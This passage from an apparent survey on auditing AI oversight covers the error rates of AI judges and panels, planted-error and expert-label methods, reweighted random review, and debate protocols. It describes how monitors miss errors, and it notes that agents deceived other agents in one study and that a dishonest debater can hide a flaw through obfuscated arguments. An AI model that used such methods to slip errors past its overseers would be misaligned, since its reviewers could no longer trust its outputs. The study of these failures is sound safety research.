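Researchers have to decide what counts as an error before they label anything. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on long web searches, one procedure examined the candidate content in each search round and produced 349 flags. A separate audit counted an error only where the agent had committed to something false, and it found none in the rounds reviewed. More careful labelling would not have removed this difference, because the two procedures defined errors differently.

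The procedure must also stay fixed once the audit begins. *NumTrace* (2026) covers AI agents that take figures from company filings. The researchers debugged their automatic scorer on one set of failing claims, froze it, and then drew a new sample for a financial analyst to review. Reusing the debugging set would have made the scorer look better than it was. For each agent, they drew 60 claims that had passed every check and 60 that had failed at least one, because about nine claims in ten pass and a simple random sample of that size would have contained few failures. They then weighted each group by its share of all claims. After weighting, 88.0% of claims tied the number to the right account by the analyst's labels, compared with 90.6% by the scorer's.

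Labels are independent only if the labeller cannot see the verdicts being audited. The annotators in *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of AI agents whose software tools return false data, saw the query, the reference answer and the agent's steps. They did not see the scorer's labels, the names of the models or each other's decisions. The analyst in *NumTrace* saw labels from two language models before deciding, so those decisions were less independent. A person who starts from an AI system's label may repeat its mistakes, and the audit then can't detect them if the audited procedure makes the same mistakes.

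Auditors often have a second person label some of the outputs, then report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can also measure agreement between a person and an automatic procedure. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator and a rule-based overseer reached a kappa of 0.90 on 60 episodes. The annotator worked from files with meaningless identifiers and no ground-truth fields.

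*When Tools Silently Lie* reports 176 true positives, 16 true negatives, 8 false negatives and no false positives on 200 runs, with success as the positive class. The scorer therefore flagged all 16 failed runs and 8 of the 184 successful ones, a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Because only 16 runs failed, the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from 81% to 100%. This is a Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the usual formula for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1.

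A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the labels. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and an answer was bad if it made an unsupported claim about one of them. In one group of 48 answers, the automatic procedure flagged all 20 bad ones and 5 of the 28 clean ones. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 17.9%, with an interval from 7.9% to 35.6%. But another language model labeled the answers, and the researchers explicitly decline to call its labels ground truth, so the real uncertainty is larger than the interval.

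### Checkable answers and planted errors

Outputs are easiest to label when the task has a known answer. A researcher can score a judge on thousands of mathematics problems or programs and estimate both error rates precisely. The check itself may have faults, as test suites do. The larger limitation is that most of these tasks are short and self-contained, so a judge's error rates on them may not carry over to a research report or a legal memo.

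Planting errors extends the method to open-ended work. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) started from questions with source passages. A language model chose one claim on which the answer depended and rewrote every passage that supported it. In one case, it changed the rise in league attendance credited to the basketball player Caitlin Clark's debut from 48% to 35%. Three models answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three then judged every answer against the original passages without being told what had changed. In a separate step, one of the three, GPT-5.4, was shown what had changed and labelled whether each answer had adopted the planted claim.

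On the 275 questions whose alterations passed all the validity checks, the judges flagged answers that had adopted the planted claim in 83% of verdicts (1,139 of 1,371) and answers that had not in 19% (209 of 1,087). The verdicts are not independent, because three judges read each answer and three models answered each question. For answers that simply repeated the false value, Selvam and Ghosh report a detection rate of 84.6%, with an interval of 81.5% to 87.6%. Treating all 1,212 verdicts on those answers as independent would have made the interval about a third narrower.

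Researchers can use planted errors to measure the detection rate for the kind of error they planted. They can also measure the false-alarm rate if the remaining outputs contain no errors, but planting errors doesn't verify that. Planted errors can't show how often a system makes mistakes in use, because the researchers decide how many to plant.

### Expert annotation in FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues relied on specialists to confirm that a long solution was correct or record what was wrong with it. The table lists the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, with the score of the best model they tested. Lojban is a constructed language with a formal grammar.

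| Dataset | Material | Correct / flawed | F1 | Flaws correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical exam questions | 62 / 160 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to hard science questions, with flawed ones written by experts | 191 / 191 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Model-written solutions to questions that apply theorems | 95 / 95 | 0.87 | 87% |
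| Standard Python650 | Proposed programs | 316 / 317 | 0.98 | – |
| Meta Python650 | Model-written arguments about whether a program is correct | 316 / 613 | 0.97 | 77% |
| Alt Meta Python650 | Arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason | 0 / 294 | – | 40% |
| CELS Law | Sentences from model-written answers on US law | 200 / 196 | 0.90 | 82% |
| CELS Lojban | Sentences from model-written answers about Lojban | 399 / 648 | 0.90 | 87% |
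| CELS Surgery | Sentences from model-written answers about surgery | 1,245 / 568 | 0.94 | 82% |

The annotations differ between sets. In the science and theorem sets, the model under test had to find the first error in the solution. In the medical set, its description of the problem had to match a clinician's. In the three CELS sets, experts labelled every sentence, and the researchers left out those on which no majority agreed. A separate Claude model decided whether the tested model's description of a flaw matched the expert's.

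The F1 scores treat correct solutions as the positive class and don't show the two error rates separately. On GPQA Diamond Plus, a score of 0.80 could come from a model that catches half of the flawed solutions and raises no false alarms, or from one that catches them all but also flags a third of the correct ones. Passing every solution unread would score 0.67. The last column is easier to interpret because it is the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the error the expert had found.

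An audit can use expert labels to estimate both rates on difficult work and to check whether a judge understood the fault. Like planted errors, these labels don't measure how common errors are in actual use, because half of the science solutions are flawed by design. The experts marked only 222 of 319 medical samples as reliable enough to use. Dropping the rest is reasonable, but the scores then apply only to cases where the right answer is clear.

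One expert is often not enough to establish which outputs were bad. A single clinician who did the same task as the models named the recorded flaw in only 34% of the flawed medical answers. The clinician's F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.44 for passing every answer. Several clinicians produced the ground truth, so these results may reflect disagreement in medicine as much as that clinician's skill.

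### Why reviewing the flags is not enough

The most common human check is to read what the procedure flagged. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to persuade, deceive or coerce other agents, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to flag false claims in the transcripts. An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of these flags were wrong. Many of the errors followed patterns, such as flagging an agent for repeating text that a tool had returned. The researchers removed 5,843 of the dataset's 91,114 findings because they fit five of these patterns.

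That repair is sensible but probably incomplete. If 23% of all the findings were wrong, that is about 21,000 findings, and more than a sixth of the remaining flags would still be wrong. Human annotators later checked a sample of the false-claim findings and rejected 15%, which is roughly consistent with that estimate.

The 23% is a share of the flags, not of the true statements, so it is neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection rate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports the same kind of percentage, with an annotator confirming 62% of the claims that an AI judge had scored as seriously distorted. To calculate the judge's detection rate, one would start with the claims the annotator considered distorted and find the share that the judge had also scored that way.

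Suppose a judge flags 160 of 1,000 outputs and a reviewer confirms that 70 are bad. If the judge missed 30 bad outputs among the other 840, its detection rate is 70%. If it missed 300, the rate is 19%. Reviewing only the 160 flagged outputs would give the same result in both cases, and if a judge flags nothing, the reviewer has no outputs to check.

Smith and colleagues found some evidence that the scorer missed false statements by asking the agents afterwards whether they had said anything they believed to be false. In 2,768 transcripts, an agent admitted a falsehood even though no flagged claim counted against it. A second check found that 795 of these admissions named a verifiably false statement. This proves that the scorer missed some false statements, but it can't show how often, because agents differ greatly in how readily they confess.

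### Random review and reweighting

The same problem arises when a screening model decides which outputs a judge will see because the screener is cheaper to run. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the judge review every output the screener flags, and each unflagged output with a fixed probability ρ. The random choice is made after the output and the flag are final, and neither model can see it, so a screener can't hide errors by never flagging anything. Outputs the judge hasn't reviewed are recorded as unreviewed, not as correct.

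The reviewed outputs are still unrepresentative, so each one needs a weight equal to one divided by its probability of review. For any quantity g, such as 1 for a bad output and 0 for a clean one, the estimated average over n outputs is

(1/n) · Σ Sᵢ gᵢ / πᵢ

where Sᵢ is 1 if output i went to the judge and 0 if not, and πᵢ is its probability of going there. That probability is 1 for flagged outputs and ρ for the others.

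When the screener misses 30 bad outputs and ρ is 10%, the judge reviews all 160 flagged outputs and about 84 of the 840 unflagged ones. The table shows the result if the random sample has exactly the expected mix of good and bad outputs.

| | In the batch | Reviewed | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 70 | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| Clean, flagged | 90 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Bad, unflagged | 30 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
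| Clean, unflagged | 810 | 81 | 10 | 810 |

Without the weights, the screener appears to catch 70 of 73 bad outputs (96%) and flag 90 of 171 clean ones (53%). With the weights, the audit correctly shows that the screener catches 70 of 100 bad outputs (70%) and flags 90 of 900 clean ones (10%).

Sampling makes the estimate noisy. The sample should contain three missed errors, but it could easily contain one or six, which would put the estimated detection rate at 88% or 54%. About once in 24 audits it would contain none, and the screener would appear to catch everything. Reviewing half of the unflagged outputs would reduce the standard error from about 12 percentage points to about 4, but it would take 420 reviews instead of 84. When errors are rare, reviewers spend most of an audit reading clean outputs to find the few errors that got through.

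Agarwal and colleagues only suggest this scheme; their own experiments score programs with tests. They also point out that the weights remove only the bias from selection. The estimate is correct on average for the judge's verdicts, but those verdicts may be wrong. The judge's error rates may also differ between the outputs the screener selects and the whole batch.

### What faulty labels do to the rates

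Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are bad, and labels 90% of the bad ones and 95% of the clean ones correctly. The reviewer's overall accuracy is 94.5%, but a third of the outputs labeled bad are clean, because the label covers 90 bad outputs and 45 clean ones. The screener flagged 63 of those 90 and 4 or 5 of those 45. The screener's measured detection rate is therefore 50%, although its true rate is 70%. Its measured false-alarm rate hardly changes, at 10.7% instead of 10%.

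If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the screener's, the effect on informedness is

measured J = true J × (share of "bad" labels that are right − share of "clean" labels that are wrong)

In the example this is 0.6 × (0.667 − 0.012), or about 0.39. Unrelated mistakes always move J towards zero, most of all when bad outputs are rare.

Mistakes that the reviewer shares with the screener make the measured detection rate too high. Suppose the screener catches 70 of 100 bad outputs, and the reviewer labels everything correctly except 10 of the 30 that the screener missed. The measured detection rate is then 78% instead of 70%. This is the main objection to using one language model to label outputs for an audit of another, especially when both come from the same developer.

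A label can also be accurate but record something different from what the judges are checking. In the study by Selvam and Ghosh, the label recorded whether an answer had adopted the planted claim, while the judges looked for any factual error. A human adjudicator reviewed 25 of the apparent false alarms. In 22 the judge had found a different, real error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear, so none was confirmed as a false alarm. For instance, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with an accounting rule that another body had issued. The labels were also wrong in 3 of 9 apparent misses, where the answer had not really adopted the planted claim.

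The 19% false-alarm rate is therefore mostly an artefact, but the true rate is not necessarily zero. Selvam and Ghosh note that finding no genuine false alarms in 25 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. They chose the cases to cover different types of answer, not at random, and one person judged them all. In 15 of the 25 cases, the answer either refused to respond or reported that the sources conflicted. A report of conflicting sources may be accurate for the altered passages its writer saw but false for the originals. Some of the "real errors" may therefore exist only because the researchers altered the sources.

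Human labels don't always settle whether an output was bad. Smith and colleagues paid 247 online annotators to rate 300 transcripts. On yes-or-no questions about an agent's behaviour, the annotators agreed with the AI scorer 75% of the time, but two annotators who rated the same transcript agreed with each other only 68% of the time. On whether a flagged statement was really false, pairs of annotators agreed in 77% of cases, but kappa was just 0.01, meaning that nearly all of that agreement is what chance would produce when most answers are "yes". The researchers read 48 of the disagreements with the scorer and attributed 12 to the scorer. Almost all the others came from instructions that were ambiguous about, for example, whether an offer to change a proposal still counts after the proposal has been rejected. A clearer definition might fix that ambiguity, but adding annotators would not.

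### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted errors is useful only if the judge does about as well on errors that occur in practice. Recchia and colleagues concede that introducing flaws is always somewhat artificial, and that theirs may differ from the errors of deceptive models or of models trained to debate. Only their medical set consists entirely of mistakes that models made unprompted, and its questions were picked to be hard for models. The best model named 80% of those mistakes and 69% of the flaws that experts wrote for the science set. The two sets also differ in subject, so the gap is weak evidence about which kind of error is easier to find.

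Planted errors could be easier to catch if they leave traces, such as an altered number that no longer fits the sentences around it. Selvam and Ghosh avoided this problem by changing the sources instead of the answer, so the model wrote the false claim in its own words and built the rest of the answer around it. But each planted error still directly contradicts a passage the judge was given, whereas a judge of the faulty tree program had no such passage and needed to derive the right bound.

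Detection rates vary with the form of the error, even when errors are planted by the same method. The judges caught 85% of errors when the answer gave only the false value, but 67% when it gave both the true value and the false one. An overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of error types in the test. A developer could measure detection separately for each type of planted error, then review a random sample of real outputs to estimate how common each type is. This would still not account for errors chosen to get past the judge.

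### Whether the judge must name the right flaw

If the verdict only sets a reward, a flag has the same effect whatever the reason behind it. The reason matters more when a person acts on the flag, because a reviewer who looks for the fault the judge described and doesn't find it may dismiss the flag and release a bad output. Recognizing that a solution is flawed and explaining why are also separate skills. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at saying what the flaw was.

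The gap is sometimes small. When the judges in *Eval-Pair Matrix* flagged an answer, they cited an altered passage in 94% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The adjudicator reviewed 23 catches and found only one that was right for the wrong reason. But a contradiction with a source is easy to locate. On the arguments that reach the right verdict about a program for a wrong reason, the best model identified the fault 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the human baseline.

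Requiring a judge to identify the right flaw also adds a source of error, because people disagree about where a solution goes wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asked for the first error. Its answer matched the expert's in 79% of the science solutions and 91% of the theorem solutions. A judge that understood every flaw might therefore score well below 100%. Some outputs also contain several errors. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the model they used to compare descriptions of errors may favour certain phrasings.

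It is safest to report two detection rates: the share of bad outputs flagged for any reason, and the share given a flag that names a real flaw. Only the first should be used to calculate J. A procedure that flags 30% of outputs at random would almost never name the right flaw, so using the second rate would give it a J of about −0.3 instead of zero.

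## One AI judge, or a panel, reading an output alone

An AI judge that reads an output alone has to find any errors itself, with no debater or critic to point out possible ones. Some judges miss most of the bad outputs, and others reject a large share of the good ones, depending on both the prompt and the model.

### From a prompt to a verdict

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. They assessed answers that Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 8B had given to questions in mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the judges. The judges received each question, its reference answer and the model's solution. One prompt asked for a one-word verdict, and another let the judge write out its reasoning first, in up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

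Reasoning helped some judges and hurt others. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's from 96% to 85.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. Laddha and colleagues attribute the drop to the judge following the solution's plausible steps to a wrong conclusion when it only needed to compare the final answer with the reference.

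A program then turns the judge's text into a yes or no. *SLMJury* uses one that looks for a boxed verdict, then tries looser patterns, and if those fail, takes whichever of the words "correct" and "incorrect" appears last. This last rule would turn "I found nothing incorrect" into a rejection. The best judges almost always gave a readable verdict, so misreadings probably explain few of their errors.

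The wording of the prompt can change how readily a judge flags errors. When the prompt encouraged partial credit and forgiveness of minor errors, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% to 77% because it began to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. A prompt that demanded strictness lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 88% to 76% when it could reason at length, because it rejected more correct answers. When Qwen3-14B gave one-word verdicts, its accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points under either prompt.

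A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier, because the judge can compare two answers instead of working out whether one is right. A developer can also ask the same judge several times and average the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes per solution. Averaging reduces random variation between runs but can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

### The tendency to accept

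The best judge in *SLMJury*, Phi-4, gave the right verdict on 89.55% of 64,824 solutions. For the three best judges, 60% to 65% of errors came from accepting wrong answers. The share of wrong solutions that a judge accepts also depends on how many solutions were wrong. If 20% were wrong, a judge with Phi-4's accuracy and this mix of errors would accept about 33% of the wrong solutions and reject about 5% of the correct ones. If the judge were equally likely to err on wrong and correct solutions, only 20% of its errors would come from accepting wrong ones, so 60% to 65% would show a strong lean towards accepting.

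Some of these acceptances may not be mistakes. The ground truth came from a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and marks the solution wrong if it finds none. If that label is wrong, a judge that rightly accepts the solution appears to have missed an error. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, eight judges with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters all scored from 87.3% to 88.0% when they could reason, although each had the reference answer and only needed to match an option. Faulty labels are a likely reason that models of such different ability all stopped near 88% on such an easy task. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their program mislabels some solutions, but expect these to be only a small fraction.

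*Catching One in Five* reports that Jain and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger tendency to approve outputs in their study of "agreeableness bias" in AI judges, with true-negative rates below 25%. Their positive class is "judged correct", so the true-negative rate is the detection rate, the share of bad outputs the judges caught. J cannot exceed the detection rate, so it was also below 0.25, however few clean outputs the judges flagged.

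*Catching One in Five* reports a similarly low detection rate, but mostly for a different reason. It tested an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each test conversation on how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalized its replies. A separate check, the gate, decided whether the conversation passed. Human reviewers then read the full transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring faults, of which the gate had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). Another batch, of 100 conversations, had 23 confirmed defects and no flags. The pooled estimate of the detection rate is about 18%.

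The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. The rubric had no category for such faults, so the judge filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate did not use the judge's scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The gate's detection rate therefore reflects how the developers connected the system more than what an AI judge can detect.

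The developers could make the gate fail every conversation on which the judge wrote a note, but that might replace missed errors with false alarms. Two annotators who read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output found defects in 16 of them (20%), while the judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 it judged. If defects are equally common in both sets, this rule would fail at least 46% of the clean conversations. The true figure could be lower, because each annotator overlooked defects that the other found.

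If a gate flags no defects, they could still be common, because the gate may miss most of them. Suppose a share x of conversations have a defect and the gate detects a share s of those, so that it catches a defect in s·x of all conversations. If s·x were 3%, the chance of no flags in 100 conversations would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. No flags in 100 therefore means, with 95% confidence, that s·x is at most about 3%. If human labels had shown that s is 20%, x would be at most about 15%. But if s is 3% or less, every conversation could have a defect. The developer can't estimate s from the lack of flags, and needs human labels or planted defects to do so.

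### Rejecting correct work

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the opposite fault when judges read a trace, which lists the steps an assistant claims to have taken to reach its answer, whether or not it took them. The researchers built 19 tasks from restaurant reviews. In one, the user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville and set requirements for budget, food and service. The assistant recommended either Le Sel, which met all three, or Chateau West, which was too expensive. The judge also saw seven review excerpts, including a complaint about an $80 meal at Chateau West.

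The trace ranged from nothing to an eight-step account in which the assistant claimed to have rechecked the requirement that the bad recommendation violated. In half of the trials, each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five judges gave 4,551 usable verdicts.

Detection rose from 99.3% with no trace to 100% with the fullest one, and the judge named the right requirement in 98% of these catches. But when the excerpts had no labels, the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%, so J fell from about 0.6 to 0.4. The table gives each model's false-alarm rates with no trace and with the fullest trace.

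| Judge | Excerpts without labels | Excerpts with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear trend |

In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the judge said it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. These rejections aren't clearly mistakes, because the judge couldn't verify the recommendation and had no option to abstain. The results with labels are better evidence of a fault in the judges. They stopped giving that explanation and raised fewer false alarms, but in three of the five models, false alarms still rose steeply as the trace became more detailed. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the judge treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it.

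Traces with more claims of checking were also longer. Chen and colleagues argue that length is not the main cause, because false alarms stopped rising between the seven-step trace and the longer eight-step one. Comparing traces of equal length, with and without claims of checking, would be more convincing. The experiment also can't explain why the two Claude models were steadier, since they share a developer and differ from the other three in several ways.

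Based on the results of this experiment, adding a detailed trace to unlabelled excerpts would lead the judges to catch about 7 more errors and reject about 105 more correct recommendations among 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad. A developer couldn't always use a judge's stated confidence to filter out the false alarms. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

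Chen and colleagues always showed the judge the review that exposed the error, so they did not test concealed errors. A false claim of checking didn't make these judges ignore evidence they could see, but a confident trace might still discourage a judge from looking for an error it has to work out for itself, as in the tree program.

### Order, padding and tone

Much of the research on bias in AI judges has them choose the better of two answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice 32% of the time, while four MiniMax models did so 12% to 15% of the time. Irrelevant padding swayed Qwen3-1.7B in 55% of cases and the MiniMax models in about 13%.

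The order in which answers appear has almost stopped affecting the verdicts of newer models. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each prompt twice to measure how often verdicts change without a swap, then subtracted that rate from their results. After this correction, swapping the answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts in two judges from 2024, but at most 6% in five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer judges tended to turn against the better answer when it was padded, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone still swayed the newer judges, though the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

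Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text and cost far less to run. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities cancels that bias, but not the bias from tone. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

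Position bias doesn't apply directly to a judge that reads a single output, because there is no second answer, but padding and tone could still affect its verdict. The judge would miss more errors in long outputs if it rewarded padding, and raise more false alarms if it punished padding. Neither study measured these effects on verdicts about single outputs.

### Why a panel adds so little

A panel of judges should in theory do much better than one. Suppose three judges each flag a bad output with probability d, independently of one another. A majority flags it if all three do, with probability d³, or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways, each with probability d²(1 − d). The panel's detection rate is therefore

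d³ + 3d²(1 − d) = 3d² − 2d³

The same formula gives the panel's false-alarm rate from a single judge's rate. Three judges that each catch 70% of bad outputs and flag 10% of clean ones would together catch 78% and flag 3%, which raises J from 0.60 to 0.76.

When judges err independently, a majority vote raises rates that are already above one half and lowers rates below it, so a panel of judges that approve most bad outputs does worse than one such judge alone. If each judge catches 25% of bad outputs and flags 4% of clean ones, a majority of three catches only 16% of bad outputs, and J falls from 0.21 to 0.15. Flagging every output that at least one of the three flags would work better here, catching 58% of bad outputs and flagging 12% of clean ones, for a J of 0.46.

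In practice, the judges are rarely independent, because an error that is hard for one model to detect is often hard for the others. One way to model this is to give each output its own probability q that a judge gets it right. The panel's accuracy is then the average of 3q² − 2q³ over all outputs. The more q varies between outputs, the higher the correlation ρ between the judges' mistakes. The table shows the effect of this correlation on a panel of three judges that are each right 80% of the time, if q follows a beta distribution, as in Yang and colleagues' model.

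| Correlation ρ | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

Yang and colleagues measured these correlations by sampling one judge repeatedly. They found values of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The beta model typically predicted panel accuracy to within one percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by eight or nine. With a correlation of ρ, a panel of K judges reduces random variation only as much as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes would. At ρ = 0.7 that number never exceeds 1.43, so adding more votes hardly helps.

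Using different models doesn't make the judges' mistakes independent. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* combined Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. If their mistakes had been independent, the panel would have been right about 97% of the time. It scored 89.61%, which is 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone. Part of the gap may come from errors in the ground-truth labels, which adding judges can't fix.

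*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested whether AI judges miss the same errors. It took true statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and altered a number or a name in some of them. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B accepted or rejected each statement without any sources. The average correlation between their misses was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. To exclude the hardest cases, the paper also analyzed only the alterations that GPT-4o could detect. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those altered numbers, about three times the share expected from independent judges with the same miss rates. They unanimously accepted only 3.1% of the altered names, but that was 18 times the expected share.

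Developers who send an output for further checks only when the judges disagree will miss the errors that every judge accepts. On the altered numbers, the judges unanimously accepted about 20% of the false statements, so checking the split votes against sources did not catch them.

### Competence, sources and independence

A more capable judge usually does better, but the gains are uneven. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% with Qwen3-1.7B to 62% with Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues found no statistically clear gain from any further step up in size. No judge they tested was best on every dataset. A judge can also be good at one subject and poor at another. In *SLMJury*, Qwen2.5-7B was given the reference answer and asked for a one-word verdict, and it was right about 96% of the time on mathematics and 59% on general reasoning.

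Access to sources made a much larger difference in the experiments by Zhou and Lin. Without sources, the judges' majority vote caught 57% of the altered numbers but also rejected 42% of the true statements, so J was about 0.15. With the relevant passages, the same judges caught every altered number and accepted every true statement. This is a best case, because each altered statement directly contradicted its passage. On 190 false scientific claims, providing full abstracts reduced the number that all three judges accepted from 10 to zero, though individual judges' misses were still somewhat correlated.

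Poor sources can make a panel's verdicts less informative. Zhou and Lin also used a simple keyword search to find evidence for the scientific claims, and had the judges recheck every claim they had accepted. With one retrieved sentence per claim, detection rose from 79% to 98%, but false alarms rose from about 40% to 70%, and J fell from 0.38 to 0.28. The search had found any of the relevant evidence for only 30% of the false claims.

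Giving a judge a source can also make it miss errors that don't depend on the source. The panel caught about 99% of self-contradictory statements without sources, but only 86% when it had to check them against a source. J still improved because the panel stopped rejecting true statements, but a developer who cares most about missed errors might prefer two separate checks.

A judge's independence from the model that wrote the output matters for the same reason as independence within a panel. Suppose the writer and the judge would each get 20% of a set of problems wrong, and the judge catches a wrong solution exactly when it would have solved that problem correctly itself. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge catches 80% of the writer's errors. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the judge would also fail on 60% of the problems the writer got wrong, so it catches only 40% of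 the errors, although it is no worse at solving the problems. Choosing a judge from a different developer may reduce this correlation but is unlikely to remove it. The three judges in *JuryProbe* came from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and their misses still had a correlation of about 0.4.

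## Debate and critique before an AI judge

In debate and critique, a second model can point out errors, so the judge doesn't have to find every one itself. If the judge only has to check the disputed point, it may be able to oversee work it couldn't assess as a whole.

### Why an honest debater should win

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with an example from code review. One model submits a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can then decide the debate by looking up the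 version, without reading the rest of the code.

The general argument in *AI safety via debate* is that if an answer is wrong, at least one of the claims supporting it must be wrong, so an honest opponent can point to that claim. If the claim rests on smaller ones, at least one of those must be wrong too, and the debate continues until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to check. If the answer is right and its defender makes only true claims, a dishonest opponent has nothing false to point to. Theorists call a debate protocol sound if a wrong answer loses to an honest opponent, which in an oversight procedure means that errors are detected. They call it complete if an honest defender of a right answer wins, which means that the procedure avoids false alarms.

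The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) considers a calculation made of m logic gates, each of which combines two true-or-false inputs. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other names one gate it says is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed value and its two inputs, which take at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

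*AI safety via debate* used complexity theory to argue that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. This result assumes that the judge decides the last step correctly and that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, which for a large program would mean documenting how and why every part works.

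### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater with limited computing power can still defeat an honest one by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments. Her example is a number that is the product of two very large primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The honest debater can only guess, and will probably pick an interval that has no factors. The judge then finds that the claim about that interval is true and wrongly accepts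 that the number is prime.

In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the prover splits its answer into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. In the last round, the judge checks a claim directly. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses the same amount if it didn't.

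Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little. The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the flaw as long as the prover can't find it either. If the prover hides the flaw among ten claims again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01.

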